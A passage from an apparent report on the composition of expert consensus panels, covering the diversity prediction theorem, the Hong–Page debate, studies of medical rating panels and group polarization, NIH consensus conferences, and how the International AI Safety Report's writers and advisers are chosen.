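Averaging over all the members removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. It leaves (*m* − *t*)² unchanged, because that term is the same for everyone. Moving the variance to the other side gives the theorem.

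Since a variance can't be negative, the mean is never further from the truth, in squared error, than the members are on average. That is a good reason to average a panel's estimates instead of picking one member at random. But it compares a panel with its own members. It doesn't show that a more varied panel beats a less varied one, because changing the members changes both terms on the right. For the original field of dam engineers, in squared percentage points:

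| True risk | Panel | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean | Error of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18 and 2 | 112.5 | 110.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 10 and 10 | 462.5 | 306.25 | 156.25 | 12.5 points |
| 20% | 18 and 2 | 242.5 | 110.25 | 132.25 | 11.5 points |
| 20% | 10 and 10 | 312.5 | 306.25 | 6.25 | 2.5 points |

Equal seats nearly triple the variance whatever the true risk is. They make the panel's mean much less accurate if the risk is 10% and much more accurate if it is 20%. The balanced panel's mean is closer to the truth only if the true risk is above 15.5%, which is halfway between the two panels' means. In the reversed field, it is closer only if the true risk is below 29.5%.

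The social scientist Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, wrote that in collective predictions diversity matters "just as much" as highly accurate models. This describes the formula fairly, since the two terms have equal weight, but it can mislead as advice on choosing members. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that raising the variance also changes the average error, except by luck, because both depend on the same estimates. In his two-person example, the variance more than triples and the squared error of the mean grows more than fortyfold. He also criticises a lecture in which Page attributed the "madness of crowds" to like-minded people who are all wrong. The members of the balanced dam panel are far from like-minded, yet the panel is badly wrong when the true risk is 10%. As Romaniega acknowledges, Page himself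 warned in a later book that picking the most diverse group makes even less sense than picking the most accurate individuals.

An appointing body doesn't know the true risk, but it can estimate how likely the dissenters are to be right. Suppose one school must be exactly right, and the body gives the dissenters a probability *q* of being that school. Its own best estimate is then 5% + 35*q* percentage points, which passes 15.5% when *q* passes 0.3. So the body can expect equal seats to produce a better average only if it thinks the dissenters, who make up 10% of experts, have more than a 30% chance of being right.

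Giving ten dissenters as many seats as the ninety engineers who disagree with them can be reasonable. If the ninety all rely on one old textbook, they provide little more evidence than the textbook does, and the ten might be the only ones who have inspected the rock. But a body that uses equal seats for this reason has already judged, at least in part, the question it is asking the panel to answer, and it ought to disclose that.

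### When members share their mistakes

A better statistical argument for including more than one school of thought is that people who trained together and use the same data tend to be wrong in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't cancel their errors.

Assume for now that every member is unbiased, meaning that their errors would average to zero over many questions. Let *s*² be the variance of one member's error. Suppose the errors of two members correlate at 0.5 if they belong to the same school and at 0 if they don't. These correlations are invented, but members of a real school probably share some errors.

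The variance of a 20-member panel's mean is the average of the 400 cells in a grid that pairs each member with every member, including themselves. The 20 cells that pair a member with themselves each contain *s*². A cell that pairs two members of the same school contains 0.5*s*², and a cell that pairs members of different schools contains zero.

- With 20 members from one school, the sum is 20*s*² + 380 × 0.5*s*² = 210*s*², so the variance is 0.525*s*².
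- With ten from each of two schools, only 180 of the 380 pairings are within a school. The sum is 20*s*² + 180 × 0.5*s*² = 110*s*², and the variance is 0.275*s*².

Including the second school therefore cuts the variance almost in half. A proportional panel of 18 and 2 has a variance in between, at 0.435*s*². On these assumptions, panel size has surprisingly little effect. Two members, one from each school, give a variance of 0.5*s*², slightly lower than 20 members who all learned the same method. If all 20 errors were independent, the variance would be only 0.05*s*².

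These results assume that both schools are unbiased. In a set of lecture slides, Page gives a more general formula for the expected squared error of a mean, which adds the square of the group's average bias to the terms for variance and shared error. If the second school has a bias of *b* and holds half the seats, it shifts the panel's mean by *b*/2, and the expected squared error becomes 0.275*s*² + *b*²/4. A panel drawn only from the unbiased school would have 0.525*s*². The mixed panel is better as long as *b* is smaller than *s*, the typical size of one member's error. If *b* is twice *s*, the mixed panel's expected squared error is 1.275*s*², more than double that of the unbiased school alone. Appointing more people from both schools won't help, because averaging doesn't reduce a bias that half the members share.

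An appointing body that can't tell which school is biased should still prefer the mixed panel. Filling every seat from one school chosen by coin toss gives an expected squared error of 0.525*s*² + *b*²/2, and both terms are larger than the mixed panel's. The argument for equal seats is therefore strongest when the body has no idea which school to trust.

The dam engineers are in a slightly different position. Their two schools are 35 points apart, so the members of at least one school must share a large error. The panel's average of 22.5% could be close to the truth only if the schools happened to be wrong in opposite directions. Finding out what is happening to the rock would probably be more useful than averaging the two estimates.

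### Can a diverse group beat the ablest people?

Advocates of diverse panels also rely on a bolder claim, about finding solutions rather than averaging estimates. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) considered an organisation hiring 20 people from 1,000 capable applicants. They argued that under certain conditions it should choose them at random rather than take the 20 with the highest test scores, and summed this up as "diversity trumps ability".

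Their main evidence is a computer simulation in which 2,000 points form a ring and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A simple program, which they call an agent, searches the ring for high values using three step sizes. An agent with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one place ahead, then four, then 11. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, the next agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can find a higher value.

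With steps of up to 12 places there are 1,320 possible agents. Hong and Page ranked them by how well they did alone, and compared the best ten with a random ten:

| Group | Average value reached by the best agents | Average value reached by random agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

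The best agents tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The randomly chosen agents had more ways to get unstuck. Individual ability also varied little. In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3.

Hong and Page also proved that, under four assumptions, a large enough random group will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best individuals from a bigger random draw. The assumptions are that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that for any other solution, some agent can improve on it, and that one agent is better on average than the rest.

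In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem nearly restates its assumptions. She gives an example with six agents, one for each face of a die. A random group chosen by 50 rolls will almost certainly contain all six agents, who together always find the best solution. The best 50 agents from 10,000 rolls will be 50 copies of the single best agent, who sometimes fails. The "diverse" group wins because it includes every agent, including the best one. In practice, an employer cannot hire 50 copies of one person, and people with the same training would divide up the work rather than repeat it.

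Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, in which agents move back and forth between two equally good solutions without anyone finding a better one. She disputed the simulation as well, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. When she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group. She concluded that randomness explained the simulation's result, since computer scientists have long known that random methods can outperform fixed ones.

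Later work has contradicted Thompson on randomness but largely supported her on what the result means for hiring. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation on 1,000 rings, and the random group won on 97.6% of them. Groups they then built to include as many different step sizes as possible beat the random ones. Thompson's test had used a measure that counts the steps 1, 2, 3 and the steps 3, 1, 2 as completely different. The benefit comes from having many kinds of step available, and random selection is just one way to get them.

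Page and the economist Daniel Kuehn replied to the counterexample that an extra condition for ties repairs the theorem, and Grim and colleagues accept this. Romaniega thinks Kuehn's remedy, a rule for breaking ties, doesn't address the problem, because choosing between two equally good solutions doesn't help anyone find a better one. The theorem does hold if some agent can always find a strictly better solution, but it is then unsurprising that the whole group reaches the best one.

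Grim and colleagues' more important finding is that the best agents on a ring of random values are lucky rather than expert, because steps that work well on one ring are no use on the next. The numbers 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the top agents on one ring and in none of the top agents on the next two. When the researchers made neighbouring points more alike, so that a good method carried over from one ring to another, groups of the best agents overtook the random groups by a small margin. The random groups regained their lead when agents had a much wider choice of steps.

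Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, explain why the random groups do so well in the original setting. Ten random agents have all 12 step sizes between them nearly half of the time, so they can try every one. Each agent has three of the 12, so by the coverage formula the chance that all ten lack a particular step size is (1 − 0.25)¹⁰, or about 6%. When Reijula and Kuorikoski added a pattern that a skilled agent could exploit, the best agents won in small groups and on simpler problems, while random groups had a slight advantage in larger groups on more complex ones. They think diversity probably helps groups in various ways, but conclude that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability.

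Results like these are sensitive to the modeller's assumptions. Romaniega proved an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", in which one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse and the group can get stuck in a disagreement. The able group performs better because it never makes that mistake and always has someone who can make progress. This fairly shows that the original result is fragile, but Romaniega's assumptions favour his conclusion as much as the original assumptions favoured the original result.

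In a model without copies, the more varied group does better on some problems and the abler group on others. In Geller and Misiurewicz's *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), some of 20 possible skills are useful on a given problem, and each member has some chance of making progress with each useful skill they have. In an abler pair, both people have the same two skills and succeed with each 70% of the time. In a more varied pair, the two people have four different skills between them but succeed with each only 50% of the time. On the hardest problems, where only one of the 20 skills is useful, the varied pair makes progress 10% of the time and the abler pair 9.1%. On the easiest, where every skill is useful, the abler pair makes progress 99% of the time and the varied pair 94%.

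Research on real groups hasn't settled the matter. According to *The Diversity Gap*, the measured effects of diversity are sometimes positive, often absent and occasionally negative. But the models differ from a consensus panel in a way that more simulations of the same kind won't fix. Every agent on the ring can see that 95 is higher than 90, so the agents accept a good suggestion from anyone at once, whereas engineers who disagree about whether water is wearing away the rock will often disagree about what would count as evidence. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) drops the assumption that scientists share one standard and finds that mixed standards lead to more satisfying results under certain conditions, though a panel must still agree on a single text.

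Even taken at face value, Hong and Page's model offers little support for equal seats. Once a group contains an agent with a particular set of steps, a second agent with the same steps adds nothing. If a panel worked like that, one engineer who understood the rock would be enough, provided the other 19 members could recognise a good argument.

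## What studies of panels show about composition

Researchers can learn how membership affects a real panel by giving the same question to panels with different members. This isn't possible with the IPCC, but medical researchers have made dozens of such comparisons, because they have used small panels since the 1980s to judge which patients should have which operations.

### How a medical rating panel works

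Most of these comparisons used the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed with the University of California, Los Angeles. Its designers wanted to measure how often doctors operate on people who don't need it and fail to operate on people who do. Clinical trials cover only some kinds of patient, so the method fills the gaps with expert judgement. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, set out the steps:

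1. Researchers review the literature and write a list of hypothetical patients, called *indications*. One has severe angina despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have run from about 200 indications to more than 3,000.
2. A panel, often of nine doctors, rates every indication at home on a scale from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse). The doctors ignore cost.
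3. The panel meets for a day or two. Members see how everyone's ratings were spread, discuss the disagreements and rate every indication again individually.
4. Researchers take the median. A median of 7 to 9 makes the operation "appropriate" for that patient, 4 to 6 "uncertain", and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". If the members are sharply split, the indication counts as uncertain whatever the median.

Members of these panels don't have to agree or sign a joint text, unlike members of panels that write consensus assessments. But these panels are much easier to study, because each produces hundreds of numbers that researchers can compare with another panel's.

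The manual recommends a mix of specialties and advises organisers to avoid people with "rigid views", much as the National Academies' planning memo did in 2025. So the medical studies varied members' profession rather than choosing them by viewpoint. Profession is a reasonable stand-in for viewpoint here because surgeons tend to think better of surgery than other doctors do.

### Changing the members changes the verdict

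*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter et al., 1995) compared two nine-member panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain. One had only chiropractors, who perform the treatment for a living, and the other had both chiropractors and medical doctors. Both panels rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate. But among the indications on which each panel's members agreed, the chiropractors judged manipulation appropriate for 33% and the mixed panel for 9%.

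Panels of surgeons also tend to judge surgery appropriate more often than mixed panels do. In a British comparison by Scott and Black (1991), a panel of surgeons rated gall bladder removal appropriate in 29% of indications, compared with 13% for a mixed panel. Leape and colleagues (1992) found 24% for surgeons and 14% for a mixed panel when the procedure was carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed neck artery to prevent strokes.

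Kahan and colleagues (1996) looked inside mixed panels instead. They divided the members into doctors who perform a procedure, doctors who treat related diseases, and primary care doctors, and counted how many indications each group rated appropriate:

| Procedure | Doctors who perform it | Doctors in related fields | Primary care doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary angiography (imaging the heart's arteries) | 58% | 45% | 23% |
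| Cataract surgery | 53% | 54% | 40% |
| Coronary bypass surgery | 47% | 39% | 31% |
| Abdominal aneurysm surgery | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| Coronary angioplasty (widening an artery with a balloon) | 36% | 42% | 27% |
| Carotid endarterectomy | 34% | 16% | 14% |

On average, the doctors who perform a procedure rated it about one point higher than primary care doctors did, which can be enough to change a panel's verdict. If every performer rates an indication 7 and every primary care doctor rates it 6, a panel with five performers and four primary care doctors has a median of 7, so the operation counts as appropriate. If a primary care doctor replaces one of the performers, the median falls to 6 and the operation counts as uncertain.

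Panellists who perform a procedure may rate it more favourably because they know the evidence better, know less about the alternatives, or earn their living from it. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, though each would imply something different about who should be on the panel.

A summary can also hide a split between professions. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) re-examined a nine-member panel on abdominal aneurysms, comparing its three vascular surgeons with the other six doctors. Across 782 indications, the surgeons' average rating was 5.1 and the others' was 4.5. When the panel rated whether surgery was necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. The surgeons also agreed more closely with the guidelines of their own professional societies. Herrin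 and colleagues could make these comparisons years later because the panel had kept individual ratings, which a committee that publishes only a joint text doesn't provide.

### How much of this is luck?

Two panels with the same mix of professions will still disagree to some extent, so a difference between a surgical panel and a mixed one could partly be chance. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) measured this disagreement in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. They drew members at random within each specialty from lists of experts nominated by specialty societies, forming three similar nine-member panels on hysterectomy and three on coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart.

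Any two of the heart panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of scenarios, and any two of the hysterectomy panels agreed in 70% to 88%. These percentages overstate the agreement, because panels that rarely call anything inappropriate will agree most of the time by chance. If two panels each picked 5% of scenarios at random to call inappropriate, they would still agree on 90.5% of them. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 when panels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels, which is moderate. The heart panels agreed much more closely on which procedures were necessary, with a kappa of 0.83.

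When Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' criteria to real patients, the share of operations counted as inappropriate could double from one panel to another. They concluded that nobody should use such criteria alone to direct an individual patient's care. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), including Shekelle, later judged the method reliable enough for measuring overuse and underuse, a less demanding purpose.

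Fitch and colleagues suspect that the hysterectomy panels disagreed more because the research on hysterectomy was weaker. If so, the choice of members matters most when the evidence is weak, which is also when governments most want a panel.

Coulter's comparison used one panel of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of profession from chance differences in who was selected. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) point out in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* that many of the early studies also made a statistical error by treating every rating as an independent observation. A surgeon who likes operating will show that preference across hundreds of ratings, and counting each one as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

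Carpenter and colleagues' own experiment avoided this fault and was far larger, with 346 participants in 20 groups. Some groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and others also included mental health professionals. Participants rated four treatments, such as antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy, for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. Profession affected the ratings more than age or sex did. For chronic fatigue syndrome, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did. In the second round, after seeing and discussing other people's ratings, participants moved about 30% of the way towards their group's median. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, so the participants may not have been typical.

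Hutchings and Raine (2006) conducted the broadest survey of this research, *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*. They found 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Profession was the only characteristic with a consistent effect. People who perform a procedure favour it, and people whose work is subject to a performance standard are more critical of it.

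Studies of panels found no clear pattern by country, though some individual comparisons showed large differences. An American panel in the 1990s considered 1% of angioplasty scenarios inappropriate and a Dutch panel 37%, perhaps because American doctors had more money to work with and a greater fear of lawsuits. International bodies report nationality and sex most carefully, but in these studies both had weaker or less consistent effects than profession. Nationality might still divide a panel on climate policy in ways that it does not divide a panel on gall bladders.

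### Which panel was right?

A panel's composition can change its verdict, and this is about as well established as anything in this field. Most of the medical comparisons can't show whether mixed panels reach better verdicts, because they had nothing to check the ratings against. The chiropractors may have been too generous about spinal manipulation, or the medical doctors on the mixed panel may have been too harsh. Hutchings and Raine prefer multi-specialty groups because they can take account of a wider range of opinions, but don't claim to have found that these groups are more accurate.

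A RAND panel rated carotid endarterectomy in 1984, when there had been only one randomised trial of the operation. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 indications, which covered about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and contradicted none. The result is encouraging for the method, but it comes from a single panel. To learn whether mixing specialties helped, someone would have to compare the ratings of Leape's surgical panel and mixed panel with the same trials.

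The English research programme behind Carpenter's study compared the ratings of the 16 groups that met in person with published research on the treatments. The ratings matched the research in 51% of 192 scenarios, a poor result for experts. Giving a group a literature review made a match more likely, and groups made up only of GPs agreed with the research more often than groups that mixed GPs with mental health professionals.

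The study directly tested mixed panels against unmixed ones, and the mixed panels did worse. That doesn't establish that narrow panels are better, because the researchers deliberately picked conditions that British doctors often treated in ways the research didn't support, and the mental health professionals might have known about benefits that no trial had measured.

### When members share a political view

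Psychologists and political scientists have studied the effect of opinion more directly, usually with members of the public. The best-known danger is *group polarization*, in which people who lean the same way tend to lean further that way after talking to one another.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 citizens of two Colorado cities for *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They met in small groups with people from their own city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is conservative. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. Both changes appeared even in what people wrote anonymously, so people weren't just being polite to their group.

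Schkade and colleagues tested no mixed groups, so their experiment can't show that mixing would have prevented the drift. Other research suggests it can. Williams and Taormina (1993) found that groups whose members all started on the same side became more extreme than groups in which a minority disagreed. This supports having some dissenters on a panel, but not necessarily giving them half the seats. An even split may even cause trouble, because Whitney and Smith (1983) found that discussion can push two tight-knit factions further apart. A compound K panel split six to six would be at more risk of this than one split nine to three, especially if each six knew that the organisers had picked them to represent a side.

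Like-minded groups don't always make poor judgments, though. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) reports two online experiments in which Americans estimated numbers on politically charged subjects. Participants saw estimates from other members of their own party and could then revise their own. Both Republicans and Democrats became more accurate and the gap between them shrank, whereas theories of polarization predict that it would grow.

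The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Becker's participants exchanged numerical estimates of a correct answer and never had to argue or look loyal in front of others, whereas the neighbours in Colorado discussed face to face what the country should do. Earlier research on polarization similarly found that people respond mainly to information when the question is factual, and more to social pressure when it concerns values. An expert panel handles both kinds of question. For example, it might estimate how many children compound K harms, then decide whether to call that number "acceptable". Having like-minded members is probably more dangerous at the second stage.

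Mixing people from different parties can also help with factual questions, if they don't focus on party. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) asked liberals and conservatives to interpret a NASA climate graph. People in mixed networks became more accurate, and the two sides converged. When the researchers displayed party logos or told participants which side their peers were on, people learned less from one another. A body that appoints members for their views might therefore do well not to label them during discussion, although readers would want to know the labels afterwards.

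The most favourable evidence for politically mixed groups comes from Wikipedia. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred editors' leanings from how much each had contributed to liberal and conservative articles, and checked these inferences against a survey. Balanced teams of committed liberals and conservatives wrote higher-quality articles than one-sided teams did. The effect was clearest for politics but also appeared in science. On the articles' discussion pages, the mixed teams had longer, more substantive debates and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules.

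The study used existing articles whose editors were not assigned at random, and partisans who are willing to work with opponents may be unusually reasonable. Its measure of quality was a score that predicts how Wikipedia's editors would grade an article. That grade reflects things like structure and references, and a well-referenced article can still be wrong. Wikipedia also has no fixed number of seats or publication date, so an editor who loses an argument can come back next month with a better source.

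Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) provide firmer evidence from an experiment with a known right answer. They had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates, and divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even if every member was wrong, and better still if one member had started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates more thoroughly and shared more of what each member knew.

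### Do experts behave like the public?

Members of an expert panel should be less easily swayed than strangers in a one-day experiment, because they have months to work, a literature to consult and reviewers to answer to. But they also have more to lose by changing their minds, since some have defended a position in print for 20 years. Expertise also doesn't stop people from judging evidence by whether they agree with its conclusion. Koehler (1993) sent parapsychologists and sceptical scientists an invented report on parapsychology, and both groups judged the research to be better when its results agreed with what they already believed.

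A larger experiment shows how beliefs can affect whole analyses. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, which first circulated in late 2024, Borjas and Breznau examined 158 researchers in 71 teams, who had all received the same data and been asked whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, while teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse.

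Breznau and colleagues (2022) had earlier analyzed the same experiment and concluded that researchers' beliefs explained very little of the variation in results. Both findings can be true, because a team's politics can push its result in a predictable direction even if most of the variation comes from hundreds of small technical choices.

Participants in the experiment also graded one another's methods, and teams with strong views in either direction got lower marks than moderate ones. If that holds for assessments, a panel of moderates might do better than one that pairs committed opponents, even though both would be balanced on average. In Shi's Wikipedia study, however, partisans outperformed moderates. Strong views may have done less harm there because Wikipedia's partisans had to agree on a shared text, while the research teams never had to face a critic before handing in their results.

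Scientists have also deliberately collaborated with their opponents. In a project published in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium tested two rival theories of consciousness on 256 people. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance on what it predicted, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the tests. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but the leading supporters didn't abandon either one. Most participants in a structured exchange between AI sceptics and people worried about AI likewise changed their views little. Such projects can produce a fair test that both sides helped design, which is valuable, but an appointing body shouldn't expect opponents' views to converge just because they work together.

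None of these studies gave the same scientific literature to expert panels with different mixes of views and later checked which panels were right. The argument that viewpoint diversity improves expert verdicts rests on studies of lay groups and Wikipedia, and on analogy. This is a reasonable case for including dissenters, but it provides almost no support for any particular ratio of seats.

### A panel with no positions at all

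The NIH consensus programme tried to avoid the problem by keeping people with a position to defend off its jury-like panels. Specialists are attached to their own results and techniques, as the chiropractors and surgeons were. Panel members could know the general field, but they couldn't have published on the specific topic or taken a public position on it. Over about a day and a half, specialists presented evidence in public and answered questions. The panel then withdrew to write, often late into the night, and read out its draft the next morning.

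Vinokur and colleagues (1985) studied six of the NIH conferences, with 86 panel members and 152 speakers. About a third of the members took part in the discussion continuously, a third now and then, and a third hardly at all. When members rated one another's contributions on a five-point scale, those whose expertise was closest to the topic averaged 4.75 and those furthest from it 2.89. An NIH panel could therefore depend heavily on the two or three members closest to being specialists, even though nobody had balanced those members' leanings.

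Carpenter and colleagues note that RAND-style panels vote in private, see a formal record of the group's views, follow a structured discussion and combine their ratings by an explicit rule. The NIH conferences did none of these things. They excluded partisans from their panels but did little to control how the panels deliberated.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon (2007) argued in *The Social Epistemology of NIH Consensus Conferences* that the conferences usually came too late to settle anything, because specialists had generally reached agreement by the time a topic had enough evidence for a conference. For example, the leading researchers were already convinced that antibiotics against the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* worked when the 1994 conference on stomach ulcers endorsed them. On her account, the panel's neutrality mattered mainly for persuading other doctors. She also doubted that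 tired panel members drafting against an overnight deadline would reason well.

If Solomon is right, the outsiders on the programme's panels rarely had to resolve a live dispute, so its record is weak evidence of whether they can. A RAND evaluation by Kosecoff and colleagues (1987) found that the conferences mostly failed to change what doctors did, even when doctors had heard of the recommendations.

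The NIH retired the programme as redundant in 2013, explaining that other organisations, such as the US Preventive Services Task Force and the medical specialty societies, had taken over work that hardly anyone did in 1977. By then, panels also received systematic reviews, which left their members less to contribute. Nobody had shown that the programme's panels were less accurate than panels of specialists.

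### Does balance earn trust?

A body might balance its panel hoping that more people will accept the verdict, even if balance doesn't change the verdict. The evidence that balance increases acceptance is the weakest of all, and some of it is discouraging.

In January 1997 an NIH panel considered whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms. It concluded that the evidence didn't justify recommending screening for all women of that age, and that each woman should decide for herself. Radiologists were furious, and the director of the National Cancer Institute, which is part of the NIH, publicly disagreed. The Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution in favour of screening. Within about two months the institute's advisers had recommended regular mammograms for women in their forties. The panel's neutrality hardly protected it once it reached an unpopular conclusion, and critics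 could say its members knew too little about mammography.

Besley and colleagues (2017) tested something closer to balance. They described a research partnership on a food risk to Americans and varied whether the partners included a university, a government agency, an advocacy group, a large food company, or some combination of these. People trusted the partnership less when it included the company, and adding the other partners did little to restore that trust. The study varied the partners' affiliations rather than their views, and it concerned research rather than an assessment. But it suggests that readers may judge a mixed panel by the member they trust least. For compound K, putting an environmentalist and a manufacturer's consultant on the same panel might reassure both sides or give each a reason to reject the report.

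Researchers could test how a panel's split affects trust with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They would give people the same report on compound K, tell some that the panel was split six to six, tell others that it was split nine to three, and tell the rest nothing about the split. They would then ask how much each person trusted the report. They should also ask how many scientists readers think consider the limit safe, because gaining trust would not be worth misleading people about scientific opinion.

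## How the international AI panels are composed

Two international bodies now write consensus assessments of AI, and Yoshua Bengio has led both. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. Under the Safety Report's rules, the writers should hold a range of views, but one person judges whether they do. The UN's rules cover members' countries, employers and gender in some detail but don't mention their views.

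### A chair who picks the writers

Thirty nations agreed at Bletchley to develop a shared report on the risks of advanced AI, and the host government commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures, sets out the rules. It calls for a process that includes "experts across a breadth of views" and for reports that make clear where experts agree, and where and why the wider expert community disagrees.

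Under the procedures, the chair makes nearly every decision. He sets the scope, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say over the text. A secretariat in what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, advises him on the choice of writers but can't overrule him. Nobody has to certify that the team covers a breadth of views, and the rules don't define the phrase.

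This arrangement is quick. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, while the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete an assessment. A chair who can appoint people can also bring in an expert on a new risk without waiting for a government to nominate one. But the range of opinion on the team depends on how hard Bengio looks for people who disagree with him.

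Bengio and the advisory panel agreed these procedures for the first report, and the procedures were to be reviewed before any later one. The page for the second report, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still presents the 2024 text, and its only logged update is a new list of advisers in July 2025. So the same rules seem to have governed the 2026 edition. In that edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content", which is hard to reconcile with the chair having the final say. They probably mean that no government or company could dictate the text. Only the 2024 rules make clear that Bengio decides when the writers disagree with him.

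### Who wrote the 2026 edition

The contributor list names 33 writers besides Bengio. Grouped by the affiliation each one gives, they come from:

| Affiliation | Writers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities and research institutes | 18 | Oxford, Stanford, Inria |
| AI safety or governance groups | 10 | Apollo Research, SaferAI, Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Think tanks and public agencies | 3 | Carnegie Endowment, Demos |
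| None ("independent") | 2 | |
| AI developers | 0 | |

The boundaries between these groups are rough, since some of the safety groups do much the same research as university departments. The count of zero writers from AI companies is certain, though, because companies took part only as reviewers. The 18 firms on the reviewer list, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, could comment on a draft but not write it. This keeps people with a direct financial interest from writing the text, but it also excludes the people who know most about the models that companies haven't released.

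About 30 civil-society organisations also reviewed the draft. Some of this outside review came from the writers' own colleagues, because five of the organisations had someone on the writing team: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI.

Ten of the 33 writers come from safety and governance groups. That is a large share, and people who join such groups probably take the dangers of AI more seriously than the average AI researcher. But affiliation is a weak guide to a person's views, as the audits of the National Academies showed. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, one of the writers, has argued with Arvind Narayanan that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society over decades. Narayanan is one of the 24 senior advisers. The others include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned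 that AI could cause human extinction, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects only modest economic gains from it. Bengio has clearly appointed some people who disagree with him, though Yann LeCun, who does not share Hinton and Russell's fears, is neither a writer nor a senior adviser.

The report's scope may explain part of the mix of experts. The 2025 report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. After consulting widely, Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. A report on those risks needs fewer privacy lawyers and more people who test models for dangerous abilities, many of whom work at safety groups. As with the National Academies' statement of task, whoever sets the question partly determines which experts are chosen.

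The 2024 principles also call for transparency about contributors' interests. The contributor list gives each person's affiliation, but not their funding, shareholdings or previous jobs. It gives no employer for the two independent writers. A National Academies committee member would have to list five years of relevant relationships, and the Academies would publish them.

### Advisers with a right to dissent

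Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel but have no formal part in choosing the writers. The panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. If its members can't agree, Bengio decides, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The Safety Report's procedures allow reviewers to dissent but not writers, the reverse of the National Academies' rule. A writer who thought a chapter exaggerated the risk of losing control of AI would have to persuade Bengio, resign or accept the chapter. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor, including Bengio, but this doesn't tell readers who disagreed or about what.

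Many of the panel members who can record a dissent in a footnote are officials. The UK government's July 2025 list of members for the *International AI Safety Report* includes a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure. It also includes the chief technology officer of Sony, whom Japan nominated. Members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, which would be awkward for someone who had just dissented.

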